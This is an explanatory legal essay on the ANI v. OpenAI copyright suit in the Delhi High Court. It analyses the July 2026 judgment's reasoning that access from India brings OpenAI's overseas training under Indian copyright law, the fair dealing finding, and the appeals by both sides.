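# Access from India and copyright infringement in ANI v. OpenAI

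## What is the case about, and which legal terms does it turn on?

*ANI v. OpenAI* is a copyright suit before the Delhi High Court. The news agency Asian News International (ANI) accuses OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, of copying its news reports without permission, both to train the chatbot and in its answers. ANI sued in November 2024. In July 2026 a judge refused to order OpenAI to stop, and took the provisional view that an exception for research covers the copying OpenAI does for training. But the judge also held that Indian copyright law can apply to the training, although it takes place on servers in the United States, because it begins with access to ANI's works from India. In November 2026 OpenAI asked the court to overturn that finding.

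Access here means requesting and receiving a web page, whether or not anyone keeps a copy. Whether such access can bring a foreign company's later copying under Indian law depends on legal distinctions that are easy to confuse.

### Two claims, four issues

ANI sells news to other news organisations. According to a running summary of the case by the law firm CMS (2026), it has more than 100 bureaus in India and abroad. Subscribers may publish ANI's reports but may not resell them. ANI also runs a public website that earns money from advertising, so the same report can appear on ANI's site and many others.

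In *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI OpCo LLC* (2026), Justice Amit Bansal divided the complaint into two claims. The training claim is that OpenAI copied and stored ANI's works to train its language models, the programs behind ChatGPT that produce text by predicting the next word. To train such a model, a developer collects a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and splits it into small numbered pieces. The model repeatedly predicts missing or following words, and the training process adjusts it by comparing its predictions with the original text. OpenAI admits that it stores ANI's works at least temporarily during training. The output claim is that ChatGPT's answers reproduce ANI's reports. One of ANI's examples was an interview with the mother of the athlete Neeraj Chopra, which ANI had translated from Hindi.

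On 3 October 2024, ANI offered OpenAI a licence to its content for $7.5 million, but the two sides did not reach a deal. That month OpenAI put ANI's website on a blocklist, which keeps the site out of future training. The Delhi High Court's order of 19 November, *ANI Media Pvt Ltd versus Open AI Inc & Anr* (2024), records that ANI asked for two immediate orders. The first would bar OpenAI from storing, publishing, reproducing or otherwise using ANI's works, and the second would stop ChatGPT from accessing those works anywhere they appear, including on subscribers' websites. OpenAI's counsel objected at the hearing that the court lacked territorial jurisdiction. Both sides agreed that this was the first such suit against OpenAI in India.

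The court then framed four issues:

1. Does storing ANI's material to train ChatGPT infringe copyright?
2. Does using it to generate answers for users infringe copyright?
3. Does OpenAI's use qualify as "fair use" under section 52 of the Copyright Act, 1957?
4. Do Indian courts have jurisdiction, given that OpenAI's servers are in the United States?

The third issue uses the American term "fair use", but the term in Section 52 is "fair dealing", and Bansal later corrected the wording. Fair use in the United States is an open-ended standard, while the Indian provision excuses fair dealing only for the purposes it lists: private or personal use, including research; criticism or review; and the reporting of current events.

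Because there was no Indian precedent, the court appointed two *amici curiae* ("friends of the court"), independent lawyers or scholars who help the judge with the law and represent neither party. Adarsh Ramanujan, a practising advocate, and Arul George Scaria, a law professor, disagreed on whether Indian law applies to the training. Six outside organisations also joined as interveners, which, unlike amici, argue for one side. Book publishers, digital news publishers and the music industry broadly backed ANI, while a start-up and two think tanks backed OpenAI.

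### What a copyright owner has to show

Copyright gives an owner a limited list of exclusive rights over a work. A restricted act is an act on that list, which only the owner may do or authorise. Making a copy is the standard example, and in India it includes storing the work electronically. Bansal quotes an earlier Delhi ruling, on a photocopying shop at the University of Delhi, for the basic rule that "if there is no exclusive right, there is no infringement." An owner who has lost money or resents what a technology company has done still has to point to a restricted act.

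Even then the owner may lose, because section 52 lists acts that do not infringe, including fair dealing. A court considering the training claim must therefore find a restricted act, and find that the act falls within the reach of the Indian statute, before it has any reason to consider fair dealing. Bansal dealt with the statute's reach first, as part of the fourth issue, and with storage and fair dealing together at the end.

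### Orders before trial

Everything the court has decided so far concerns an interim injunction, an order that restrains a defendant until the case is over. Because the judge rules before any trial, the claimant must show a *prima facie* case, meaning one that looks good enough at first sight, but need not prove it in full. The judge also considers which side would suffer more from a wrong order (the "balance of convenience") and whether money could later repair the harm. Bansal treated the public interest as a fourth consideration.

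A prima facie view does not bind the final decision. Near the end of the 135-page judgment, Bansal writes that his observations have no bearing on the outcome of the suit. This applies to both the finding in OpenAI's favour and the one against it.

Bansal heard the application as a single judge, which is how a High Court usually hears a suit at first instance. An appeal from his order goes to a Division Bench, which is two judges of the same High Court.

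### A court's power and a statute's reach

Suppose two neighbours from Delhi are on holiday in France, and one hits the other with a car. The injured neighbour sues back home. A Delhi court can hear the case because the driver lives in Delhi, but Indian speed limits did not apply on the French road. The judge would have to use the French limit to decide whether the driver was going too fast. A claim based only on a breach of the Indian limit would fail, even though the court had the power to hear it.

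Territorial jurisdiction is the court's power to hear the case. A statute's territorial scope is the range of places where an act must occur for the statute to govern it. A connecting factor is a fact that ties an act to a country's law, as the place of the accident in the example ties the driving to French traffic rules. This fact need not be unlawful in itself; being in France, for example, is lawful.

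The fourth issue the court framed in 2024 used the word "jurisdiction" for both questions. OpenAI also combined them at first, but Bansal separated them. Reuters' *OpenAI seeks to block Indian media groups from copyright lawsuit* (2025) described OpenAI's first response to the suit as an argument that Indian judges could not hear the case because the servers were abroad.

The judge readily accepted jurisdiction. Section 62(2) of the Copyright Act lets an owner sue where it carries on business, and nobody disputed that ANI has its head office in Delhi. OpenAI also offers ChatGPT to users there, and the answers ANI complains of appeared there in response to its own prompts. OpenAI had pointed out that ChatGPT's terms of use require disputes to go to the courts of San Francisco. ANI replied that infringement has nothing to do with a contract between OpenAI and its users, and that a party cannot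 sign away its right to sue under the Act. The judge did not discuss the terms of use.

None of these facts shows that the training falls within the Act's scope, because ANI's office would be in Delhi wherever OpenAI trained its models. OpenAI argued that the Act applies only within India and that the copying for training happens abroad. For the Act to apply, something had to tie the training itself to India, so the judge considered access from India.

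### The result of 24 July 2026

On a prima facie view, Bansal accepted jurisdiction, held that applying the Act to the training would not extend it beyond India, found no infringement on either claim, and refused the injunction. *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026), a note by the Indian law firm AZB & Partners, calls the order India's first judicial examination of jurisdiction over cross-border AI training.

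The output claim failed mostly on its facts. Justice Bansal found that the answers did not substantially reproduce ANI's articles, and that ChatGPT had produced the answers by looking up web pages when asked, with no sign that it had memorised the articles in training. The facts also weakened the training claim, because ANI's sample articles had all appeared after the cut-off dates for the models' training data (April 2022 for GPT-4 and April 2024 for GPT-4o). Bansal saw "no factual foundation" in ANI's pleading for a finding of infringement through training, but he still examined the claim because OpenAI had admitted the storage.

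On fair dealing, Bansal applied a purpose test and then a fairness test. The purpose had to be one listed in section 52(1)(a), and OpenAI relied on "private or personal use, including research". ANI objected that a company's use of its reports for profit is not private. Bansal answered that "private" can describe a company as well as a person, and that other parts of section 52 expressly exclude commercial use while this one does not. He added that OpenAI stores the works where the public cannot access them. He read "research" in light of current technology to include learning by machines. He found no single test for fairness in the Indian cases, so he put together three questions of his own: whether OpenAI used the works only for training, whether the use competed with ANI or damaged it, and whether ChatGPT serves the public interest. He answered all three in OpenAI's favour, noting that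 ANI had produced no evidence of lost subscribers or revenue.

The remaining tests for an injunction also went against ANI. ANI had put a price on its content, so money could compensate it if it won at trial. It could also have blocked OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that automatically request web pages and pass them on for storage, but had not. The judge weighed this against the interests of the millions of people in India who use ChatGPT and the Indian companies building their own language models.

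### Both sides challenge the judgment

ANI appealed first. According to Srivastava's *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT*, ANI argues that the list of exceptions in section 52 is closed, and that treating commercial exploitation on this scale as "private or personal use" widens the exception beyond what Parliament wrote. ANI also asks why OpenAI pays publishers such as the *Financial Times* for licences if the use is free anyway, and how an injunction would do such harm to AI development when OpenAI itself calls ANI's content a minuscule fraction of its training data. The last point seems a good argument against refusing an injunction, though it does little to show that the storage infringes. Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) gives the same core argument about the closed list.

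OpenAI's challenge goes to a different part of the judgment, the finding that Indian law applies to the training. The main dates up to that filing are these:

- October 2024: ANI offers a licence; OpenAI blocklists ANI's website.
- 19 November 2024: the suit comes before the High Court, which frames the four issues and appoints the amici.
- 4 July 2025: the court admits the six interveners, on legal questions only.
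- 27 March 2026: arguments end, after 32 hearings by CMS's count.
- 24 July 2026: the single judge refuses the injunction.
- 7 September 2026: Jha, in *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief*, reports ANI's appeal.
- 15 September 2026: a Division Bench of Justices Avneesh Jhingan and Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora asks OpenAI to respond and sets the next hearing for 5 December. As Hindustan Times' *OpenAI vs ANI* (2026) reports, the bench declines to restrain OpenAI before hearing it.
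- 21 November 2026: OpenAI files its challenge to the finding on Indian law.

Most of what is publicly known about the November filing comes from Reuters' *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026). Reuters has a stake in the matter because it owns 26% of ANI. The article discloses the holding and repeats Reuters' statement that it has no part in ANI's business practices or operations. It also includes a reply from ANI, but OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The article's one-sentence quotation from the filing is the safest part to rely on: "The training claim admittedly concerns acts occurring entirely outside the territory of India."

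## What did the July 2026 judgment say about access from India?

The Delhi High Court's ruling covers the finding that OpenAI wants overturned in paragraphs 36 to 55, which fill ten of its 135 pages. More than half of that space records the lawyers' arguments. Bansal's own reasoning on whether Indian law applies to the training takes less than three pages, and much of it is quoted from earlier cases. Three days later he issued a correction, the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI Opco LLC* (2026) of 27 July, but it only replaces the name of an American case in paragraph 80, where he discusses whether language models memorise their training text.

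### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI's senior counsel, Amit Sibal, began by pointing out that ANI had combined two causes of action in one suit. A cause of action is the set of facts that a claimant must prove to win. The output claim rests partly on answers that appeared on a screen in Delhi, while the training claim concerns copying and storage on servers abroad. Sibal argued that ANI had to show separately for each claim why the court could hear it, and that showing this for the answers would not help it with the training.

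He then cited the Copyright Act, which OpenAI reads as confined to Indian territory. OpenAI bases this reading on section 1(2), which extends the Act to the whole of India, together with section 62, which sets out where owners may sue. Sibal also addressed an argument based on OpenAI's Indian customers. When someone sues a foreign website in Delhi, the courts there ask whether the business behind it has deliberately sought customers in the area, a test known as purposeful availment. Sibal called the test limited and said it cannot give a court jurisdiction over causes of action that arose outside India.

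OpenAI had argued this since early in the case. Wolters Kluwer's *Does Human Learning equal Machine Learning?*, a blog post on the hearings of February and March 2025, reported OpenAI's argument that none of the relevant acts had taken place in India.

ANI's reply, as Bansal records it, was about the court's power to hear the suit. ANI argued that the location of the servers was "of no consequence" because ANI has its office in Delhi, and OpenAI collects subscription fees from users there and advertises in India. The publishers and the music industry, intervening on ANI's side, made similar points about paying subscribers and works first published in India. In these recorded submissions, neither ANI nor the interveners explained why the Indian Act should govern copying on an American server. The argument Bansal adopted came from one of the amici.

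### The two amici disagree

Ramanujan and Scaria both thought the court could hear the suit, but they disagreed about the Act. Ramanujan said the training process involves accessing and transmitting data from India before OpenAI stores it overseas. He wanted the court to look at the process "in a holistic manner", including the Indian steps.

Scaria agreed with OpenAI. In his view, the entire training process takes place abroad, and accessing data from India does not bring the alleged infringement under the Indian Act. He pointed to *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a British case in which Getty did not press its training claim because the training had happened outside the United Kingdom.

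The two amici differed on the legal question of whether a step that comes before the copying can help decide which country's statute governs the copying. Wolters Kluwer noted that neither seemed to contest that OpenAI's acts engaged the owner's right of reproduction. The judgment also records no disagreement between them about the sequence of events, in which access came first and storage abroad followed.

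Ramanujan had said that the court would not lack jurisdiction just because the training occurs elsewhere. Bansal used the same idea to answer a different question, whether the Act applies. He did not mention Scaria's contrary view or the *Getty* case in his own reasoning.

### The short answer on jurisdiction

In paragraph 44, Bansal separated the question of whether the court has territorial jurisdiction from the question of whether the Copyright Act applies to training that OpenAI says takes place on servers outside India.

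The judge dealt with jurisdiction in four short paragraphs (45 to 48). Besides section 62(2) of the Copyright Act, he relied on section 20 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the general Indian rule on where to sue. Section 20 allows a suit where the defendant does business or where part of the cause of action arises. OpenAI offers its services to users in Delhi, and ChatGPT had answered ANI's prompts there.

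SpicyIP's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), a two-part commentary on an Indian intellectual property blog, criticises the use of section 20. Bansal explained little about how the section applied, and the post warns that a claimant may now be able to choose a court by choosing where to type prompts into the defendant's chatbot. This is a fair worry for later cases, but it makes no difference to this one because section 62(2) alone gives the Delhi court jurisdiction. However, Bansal also relied on the place where ChatGPT answered ANI in deciding that the Act can apply to the training.

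### Three reasons for applying Indian law to the training

In paragraph 51, the central passage, Bansal described the storage of ANI's works on American servers as "a terminal step in the chain of events" that begins with "access of copyrighted works from India and transmission of the same abroad". He accepted OpenAI's main legal premise, that the Act has no force outside Indian territory. But in his view a court applying the Act need not "sever the chain of events" and consider only the last step.

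Bansal and OpenAI therefore agree that the Act does not apply outside India. OpenAI says that the copying happens abroad, but Bansal includes the earlier steps in what the court has to consider.

He also reasoned in paragraph 51 that if only the last step counted, infringers could avoid Indian copyright law by moving that step to servers abroad. For this reason, he provisionally found OpenAI's argument "untenable".

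Bansal's remaining reason, in paragraph 54, was that the scraping and the training "cannot be entirely divorced from the output claim", which is ANI's complaint about ChatGPT's answers. That complaint rests on the training, and the answers appeared in Delhi, so he was "not inclined to separate the two causes of action". He also drew on two earlier Delhi decisions, *Blueberry Books* and *Neetu Singh*, neither of which concerned AI training.

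His conclusion in paragraph 55 is more cautious than these reasons. He had written "I hold" on jurisdiction, but on the Act's reach he wrote only that it "cannot be said at this stage" that the training claim would involve applying the Act outside India. Read strictly, this rejects OpenAI's objection for now without declaring that the Act governs the training. AZB & Partners read it similarly, and say that whether the Act governs all aspects of overseas training remains open for trial. In the rest of the judgment, however, Bansal tested the storage against the Act's rules on reproduction, infringement and fair dealing as if the Act applied.

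### Access as an infringing act or as a connecting factor

Access from India could matter in two ways. If access were itself a restricted act and happened in India, OpenAI would have done something in India that the Act regulates, so the Act would apply without relying on a chain of events. Alternatively, access could be lawful and still be a connecting factor between the later copying and Indian law.

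Bansal identified storage as the act that engages ANI's rights, and he treated it as reproduction whether it is temporary or permanent. He never held that access infringes copyright. He found nothing wrong with how OpenAI had obtained the articles, because the text was freely available on ANI's website and ANI did not allege that OpenAI had broken through a paywall or used pirated copies. So he treated access as a connecting factor, though he did not use that term.

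Setting out the steps one by one shows where the difficulty lies.

| Step | Where it happens, on Bansal's account | What he found about it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to ANI's works | "From India" | No finding that it is a restricted act |
| Transmission abroad | From India to another country | No finding that it is a restricted act |
| Storage for training | United States | Reproduction, but provisionally excused as fair dealing |
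| ChatGPT's answers to ANI's prompts | Delhi | No substantial reproduction of ANI's articles |

The only step that he found to be a reproduction of ANI's works is the storage, and the storage is in the United States.

Innocent access can serve as a connecting factor, but its relevance depends on what it connects to India. In the earlier example of the two neighbours on holiday, the driver's presence in France made the French speed limit apply because the driving, which is what a speed limit regulates, took place there. Access from India shows where a step before the copying took place, but not where the copying itself did.

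Suppose someone scans half of a book in Delhi and the other half in Dubai. Indian law applies to the Delhi half even though the scanning ended in Dubai, because the Act protects any substantial part of a work, and half a book is a substantial part. Now suppose someone buys an Indian newspaper in Delhi and photocopies it in Dubai. This also begins in India and ends abroad, but nobody copied anything in India, so it would be odd to apply the Indian Act to the photocopying.

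Bansal's refusal to treat the steps separately makes good sense in the book example. If training is more like the newspaper example, he needs a further argument, and paragraph 51 does not contain one. One of two possible sources for that argument is the technology. If a machine in India makes a copy while a crawler fetches ANI's pages, a restricted act may have occurred in India, and the claim would not have to depend on access. Bansal made no such finding.

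The other is the scope of the statute. A court could hold that the Act covers copying abroad whenever enough of the surrounding events happened in India. A defender of the judgment could say that this rule does not really apply the Act abroad, because a real part of what happened took place in India. But access is a very weak requirement. Anyone who copies an Indian work abroad must first have obtained it, often from India. If that is enough to bring the copying under the Act, then Bansal's concession that the Act stops at the border excludes very little.

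### What "from India" means

It is also unclear which part of the access took place in India. "Access from India" can mean that the page came from India or that the machine requesting it was there. Bansal's reference to transmission abroad suggests he meant that ANI's articles were sent from India to OpenAI. But in this passage he made no finding on where ANI's web server or OpenAI's crawler is located, and an Indian company can rent web hosting in almost any country.

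SpicyIP makes the closest criticism of the passage on this point. It finds the implications of the "terminal step" remark unclear and asks whether Bansal meant only that foreign servers do not by themselves defeat the court's jurisdiction. It also objects that OpenAI accessed the works online, not "from India" as such, and that the alleged copying and training took place on servers in the United States.

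Evidence at trial could answer the objection by showing that the pages did come from a machine in India. Without such evidence, "from India" may mean only that ANI is an Indian company with an Indian website. That is a good reason to let ANI sue in Delhi, but it does not show that any part of the training took place in India.

The word "transmission" raises a similar problem, because paragraph 51 lists transmission as a link in the chain without specifying whose act it was. A crawler sends a request, and the website's server sends the page back. If the page travelled out of India, the server hosting ANI's site sent it at OpenAI's request. OpenAI caused the transmission, which was possible because ANI had chosen to publish on the open web.

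### How strong is the evasion argument?

Evasion is most worrying when a company would otherwise have copied the material in India. For example, an Indian developer might build a chatbot for Indian users, collect Indian news for it, and rent servers in Virginia only so that no copy ever exists in India. If the Act's application depended on the last step alone, the developer could avoid it just by renting those servers. A judge has good reason to resist that result.

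Nothing in paragraphs 36 to 55 suggests that OpenAI chose its servers for this purpose. It is an American company that trains its models in the United States. Bansal wrote of infringers who "shift" the last step abroad, but OpenAI had no such step in India to shift.

The argument is also partly circular, because who counts as an infringer depends on how far the Act reaches. If the Act covers only copying in India, a company that copies in the United States does not infringe it and so is not evading it.

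ANI could still rely on American copyright law, which governs copying on American servers. India and the United States both belong to the Berne Convention, the treaty under which states protect works from one another's territory. ANI would face the cost of suing far from home, under a law that may treat training differently. That is a disadvantage for an Indian publisher and perhaps a reason for Parliament to extend the Act, but it is a weaker argument than Bansal's argument about escaping Indian copyright law by choice of server.

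### Does the link to ChatGPT's answers survive?

Paragraph 54 avoids the uncertainty about access, because the answers to ANI's prompts undoubtedly appeared in Delhi. It also responds directly to Sibal's opening point that the two claims need separate grounds. But deciding to hear two claims together does not settle which law governs each one. If the neighbour injured in France also wanted repayment of a loan made in Delhi, one Delhi judge could hear both claims, and the French speed limit would still apply to the driving.

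Bansal dealt with the Act's reach before he examined any of the answers, when he had only ANI's allegation that they came from training on its articles. Later in the judgment, he found that the answers came from web searches instead of training, and that they did not substantially reproduce ANI's articles. He did not go back to paragraph 54 to consider how these findings affected his reasoning there.

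The finding that the answers did not infringe has a limited effect on paragraph 54. A court must decide which law applies before it can decide whether anyone has broken it, so a statute can govern an act that turns out to be lawful. If paragraph 54 had rested only on the fact that OpenAI provides answers in India, it could still stand after a finding that those answers did not infringe.

The finding about where the answers came from is more serious. Bansal joined the two claims because, in his words, "the output claim is based on training of the LLM". But he later found that, for the examples in ANI's plaint, the answers in Delhi drew on articles that were not in the models' training data. Those answers therefore do not connect the storage of ANI's older articles in the United States with anything that happened in India.

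ANI could still link the copying in the United States to the answers in India, because it called its examples illustrative and Bansal left memorisation as a disputed question for trial. If ANI later produces an answer that repeats an article from the training data, that answer will connect the two directly. The judgment contains no such example.

The broader argument is that training contributes to every answer. In describing the technology, Bansal noted that a model uses both its training and the retrieved material when it answers with the help of a web search. This is true, but the argument would make access irrelevant, because offering a chatbot in India would bring all of its training under Indian law, including training on a Brazilian newspaper that no one had ever accessed from India.

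Bansal treated training and answers together when he asked whether Indian law applied, which is also in tension with his reasoning on fair dealing. To decide that OpenAI's use was private, he separated the two. He described training as "completely an internal process", in which no third party receives ANI's material, and compared it to research, a closed activity that comes before the output the public sees.

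Ramanujan had treated training and answers as one process on both questions. He argued that although training itself was private, the use was not, because training leads to answers for the public. Bansal's two positions are not strictly contradictory. Fair dealing depends on what OpenAI does with the stored copies, while the territorial question depends on what ties the storage to India, so a judge may group the facts differently for each. But paragraph 54 then needs a separate reason for treating training and answers together, and the one it gives is the causal link that the evidence failed to show.

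### Commentators disagree about what ties the training to India

Commentaries differ on which of Bansal's reasons decided the point. A case note from Conventus Law emphasizes the chain that begins with access to the works and their transmission from India. A summary on the legal site Mondaq emphasizes the refusal to separate the claims. According to the summary, the training claim stayed within Indian law because the output claim was premised on training and the output appeared in India.

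AZB & Partners describe the chain accurately, but the practical advice they draw from it does not mention access. They tell foreign AI companies that both claims can come before Indian courts, at least provisionally, if the copyright owner is based in India and the company's services and outputs reach Indian users. This is sound advice about the court's power to hear a suit, but it does not address why the Act should govern the copying, which paragraph 51 was meant to settle.

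The lawyers Bhalla and Singhal depart further from the judgment's text in *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms*. They say that Bansal applied Indian law because users in India consume the outputs and because the effects of the alleged infringement are felt there. Bansal did not state a rule based on effects, though such a rule would be easier to defend than one based on access, since it would explain why Indian law has an interest in the matter. They also say he decided that ChatGPT's terms of use were irrelevant, but he did not decide that.

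The sharpest criticism of this result is in TechnoLlama's *Llama in India*, a blog post by the copyright scholar Andrés Guadamuz that otherwise praises the judgment. He calls it "the only part of the ruling I find dubious". He thinks there are good reasons to treat training and outputs as separate acts, and that merging them does what the limit on extraterritorial effect is meant to prevent. He describes the judgment as placing training and outputs in a single chain, but the chain in paragraph 51 runs from access to storage, and outputs come in only at paragraph 54. His criticism is strong against paragraph 54 but mostly doesn't address the argument about access.

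The choice between these readings would decide other cases. If access is what counts, the Act would apply to a developer that crawls Indian news sites and trains in the United States but offers nothing to users in India. It would not apply to a developer that serves Indian users with a model trained only on material from other countries. If outputs or effects are what count, the Act would apply to the second developer but not the first.

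Neither reading clearly covers a more common situation. Bansal noted that developers usually take web text from large existing collections of crawled pages, such as Common Crawl. A developer that downloads a collection containing ANI's articles from an American server has not itself accessed anything from India. Someone else did so earlier, for other purposes, and paragraph 51 does not address whether a chain can begin with another organisation's access.

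## What does OpenAI's November 2026 filing ask for, and what depends on it?

Reuters reports that OpenAI's filing of 21 November asks the Delhi High Court to overturn the finding that Indian law applies because OpenAI accessed the content from India, and to rule that the Copyright Act cannot cover training on servers abroad. OpenAI won in July, but on a provisional reading of the research exception, and ANI is now challenging that reading. The filing would give OpenAI a second defence, because OpenAI needs no exception if the Act does not cover training in the United States.

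The second request matters more. Bansal concluded only that, at this stage, he could not say the training claim would extend the Act beyond India. If the appeal judges removed that finding and left the question for trial, OpenAI would gain little. To defeat the training claim, it needs them to rule that the Act does not apply.

### OpenAI's two arguments

OpenAI's first argument in the November filing, as Reuters reports it, is only that accessing content does not breach copyright. It had made a broader argument before Bansal. Singh (2026), in *India's First GenAI Litigation And The Case For A Statutory Licensing Model*, records OpenAI's submission that no infringement arises under section 14, which lists the owner's exclusive rights, when the content comes from a legitimate source such as a freely accessible website. On that view, OpenAI would not need fair dealing. But a lawful source does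 not make later copying lawful. For example, someone who borrows a library book may still infringe copyright by photocopying all of it.

That makes it easier to accept but less useful to OpenAI. Bansal used access to connect the later storage with India and never held that access itself infringes, so OpenAI could lose even if it is right that access is lawful.

OpenAI therefore also argues that the training took place wholly abroad. 凤凰网's *OpenAI反问印度法院* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, adds OpenAI's argument that accessing public content from India and transmitting it does not mean that the training happened in India. This answers Bansal's reasoning, because access and transmission were the two steps in his chain of events that took place in India.

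OpenAI's filing describes the training claim as "admittedly" about acts entirely outside India, which suggests that ANI has conceded the point. ANI has not disputed that the servers are abroad, but it told Reuters that OpenAI's training starts with taking content from ANI's website in India, and that Indian law therefore applies. Whether all the acts took place abroad depends on whether training includes collecting the text or begins only once the text is in OpenAI's storage.

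ANI did not make this argument in its recorded submissions to Bansal, but has now adopted it from Ramanujan, one of the amici.

In that argument, "taking" could mean receiving a page or keeping a copy. If ANI means receiving, it still has to explain why a lawful step in India makes the Act apply to later copying. If it means copying, it needs evidence that OpenAI made a copy in India.

凤凰网 notes that OpenAI does not challenge the fair dealing finding, which is in OpenAI's favour. Neither news report mentions a challenge to the court's power to hear the output claim.

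### Can a winning party challenge a finding?

ANI's appeal is procedurally simple because ANI asked for an injunction and did not get one. The case, CS(COMM) 1028/2024, is a commercial suit, so the Commercial Courts Act, 2015 governs appeals. Section 13 gives a person "aggrieved" by an order sixty days to appeal. For orders made before the final judgment, it allows appeals only from the kinds listed in Order XLIII of the Code of Civil Procedure, which include orders refusing an interim injunction. ANI appealed in early September, within the sixty days. The court first listed the appeal for 14 September, according to Business Standard's *Delhi HC to hear ANI's copyright appeal against OpenAI on September 14* (2026), and took it up the next day.

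OpenAI's position is different because a party appeals against what a court ordered, and Bansal ordered nothing against OpenAI. In *Banarsi v. Ram Phal* (2003), the Supreme Court of India restated the rule that a party cannot appeal against a mere finding.

Once the losing side has appealed, however, Order XLI, rule 22 of the Code gives the winner two options. It can defend the result, without filing a separate challenge, by arguing that the judge should also have decided some other issue in its favour. Or it can file a cross-objection, a formal challenge that the court hears together with the appeal. Parliament amended the rule in 1976 to let a party file a cross-objection against an adverse finding even if it won overall. These rules cover appeals from final judgments, and Order XLIII extends them, so far as they fit, to appeals from interim orders.

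The judges could still decide a cross-objection if ANI withdrew its appeal, or if the court dismissed the appeal because ANI failed to appear. ANI therefore could not keep the finding on Indian law just by abandoning its appeal. OpenAI would not have this protection if it simply argued the point in response to the appeal.

Neither Reuters nor 凤凰网 says which kind of filing OpenAI made, but it is most likely a cross-objection. A party cannot appeal a mere finding, and a separate appeal would also have been late. The sixty-day limit ran out on 22 September, and OpenAI filed 120 days after the judgment. In *Government of Maharashtra v. Borse Brothers* (2021), a case about arbitration appeals under the same time limit, the Supreme Court said that courts should excuse only short delays, and only in exceptional cases. A cross-objection is due within a month after the respondent receives notice of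 the hearing date. OpenAI may have missed that deadline too, since the bench issued notice on 15 September, but rule 22 expressly allows the court to extend it.

### The hearing of 5 December

The court was due to hear the matter on 5 December 2026. As of that day, no report had appeared on whether the judges heard arguments or postponed the case. The date was a Saturday, but it is unlikely to be a reporting error, because Business Standard and Srivastava both gave it in September and Reuters repeated it on 30 November.

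Section 14 of the Commercial Courts Act sets a target, which courts can miss, of deciding appeals within six months of filing. For ANI's appeal, that means early March 2027.

### Four possible outcomes

The Division Bench could accept or reject OpenAI's argument on territorial scope and ANI's argument on fair dealing. The table covers only outcomes in which the Bench decides both points clearly.

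| Does the Act cover training abroad? | Does fair dealing excuse the storage? | What remains of the training claim |
|---|---|---|
| No: OpenAI's challenge succeeds | Yes: ANI's appeal fails | Very little. ANI would have to prove copying in India and then defeat the exception with evidence at trial. |
| No: OpenAI's challenge succeeds | No: ANI's appeal succeeds | A claim for any copying that ANI can prove took place in India, without the exception to excuse it. |
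| Yes: OpenAI's challenge fails | Yes: ANI's appeal fails | The claim as it stood in July: Indian law provisionally applies, and the exception provisionally excuses the storage. |
| Yes: OpenAI's challenge fails | No: ANI's appeal succeeds | A provisional case that storage in the United States infringes Indian copyright. ANI would still have to pass the other tests for an injunction. |

None of these outcomes would formally end the suit, because the appeal concerns only an interim order. The trial judge would still find it hard to depart from a clear ruling on the Act's reach, since that is mainly a question of law. The judge would have more freedom on fair dealing, which depends partly on evidence about what OpenAI stores and whether ANI has lost business.

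If OpenAI wins on territorial scope, the bench may never decide whether fair dealing excuses the storage. Indian developers would then have no appellate ruling on the question that matters most to them. A company that trains its models in India cannot argue that its training is outside the Act, so it depends on the fair dealing exception. The Delhi High Court's judgment mentions Sarvam AI, an Indian company that launched a language model in February 2026.

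The second combination would be worse for such companies. A foreign developer could train abroad on Indian news without a licence under Indian law and then sell its chatbot in India, while a competitor training in Bengaluru would need one. Bansal refused the injunction partly to protect the development of Indian language models, but this outcome would give developers a reason to train outside India.

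If both challenges fail, ANI can still try to win at trial. *Delhi High Court holds AI training to be prima facie fair dealing*, a note by the Indian law firm Fox Mandal, lists among the disputed questions whether OpenAI stores training data permanently to memorise and reproduce ANI's works. ANI could also bring the evidence of lost subscribers or revenue that Bansal found missing. It would also have to identify articles that OpenAI trained on, since its examples so far all postdate the training.

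### What ANI could gain from winning both points

The last row is ANI's best outcome, but ANI would not automatically get an injunction. Bansal also found that money could compensate ANI and that an order against OpenAI would hurt the public. Appeal judges are reluctant to overturn such conclusions. Under *Wander v. Antox* (1990), a Supreme Court decision on interim injunctions, they should not replace the first judge's discretion with their own unless that judge exercised it arbitrarily or ignored settled legal principles. The bench can more easily review ANI's argument that Bansal misread section 52, because that is a question of law.

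According to Srivastava, ANI also argues that a court should weigh the existence of a market for licences when deciding whether a use is fair. This argument is stronger than asking why OpenAI pays other publishers, because unpaid use could damage a market in which ANI hopes to sell. But the same report says OpenAI's licences with those publishers cover both training and distribution. Some of the money may pay for the right to show articles to users, so the licences alone do not establish a market price for training.

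ANI also told Reuters that the judges will have to decide whether a company with revenue in the billions may rely on an exception meant for private use and research. OpenAI's income may be relevant to fairness, but not to whether the copying took place where the Act applies.

An injunction might change less than ANI wants. OpenAI told the court that it had blocked ANI's website from training and ChatGPT's search function. Its crawlers can still find ANI's reports on subscribers' websites, although Bansal replied that subscribers could block the crawlers too. ANI also wants OpenAI to delete the copies it already holds. OpenAI answers that deletion would give ANI its final remedy before trial and would conflict with a duty under American law to preserve the training data.

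An Indian court can order a company before it to act abroad, so it could order deletion even though the servers are outside India. But a judge would be reluctant to issue an order that the company could not obey without breaking another country's law, which is another reason to expect any remedy to be money awarded after trial.

### Why the output claim survives

Reuters writes that a win for OpenAI could leave Indian publishers unable to challenge offshore training in Indian courts. They could still sue over what a chatbot shows to users in India. OpenAI's counsel, Sibal, told Bansal that the output claim and the training claim need separate grounds. Separating the two more firmly makes it harder for OpenAI to use the place of training as a defence to the output claim.

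OpenAI might say that its computers also compose the answers abroad. That objection would be weaker here, because the company delivers each answer to a reader in India. Similarly, a foreign publisher that mails an infringing book to a customer in Delhi cannot defend itself by saying that it printed the book in Virginia.

ANI could also use evidence about training to support the output claim. If ChatGPT repeated most of an ANI article that it had memorised, the article's presence in the training data would help show that the answer was a copy rather than a coincidence. ANI could sue over the answer in India even if the Act did not cover the storage that made it possible, but the remedy would then cover only the answers, not every article in OpenAI's training data.

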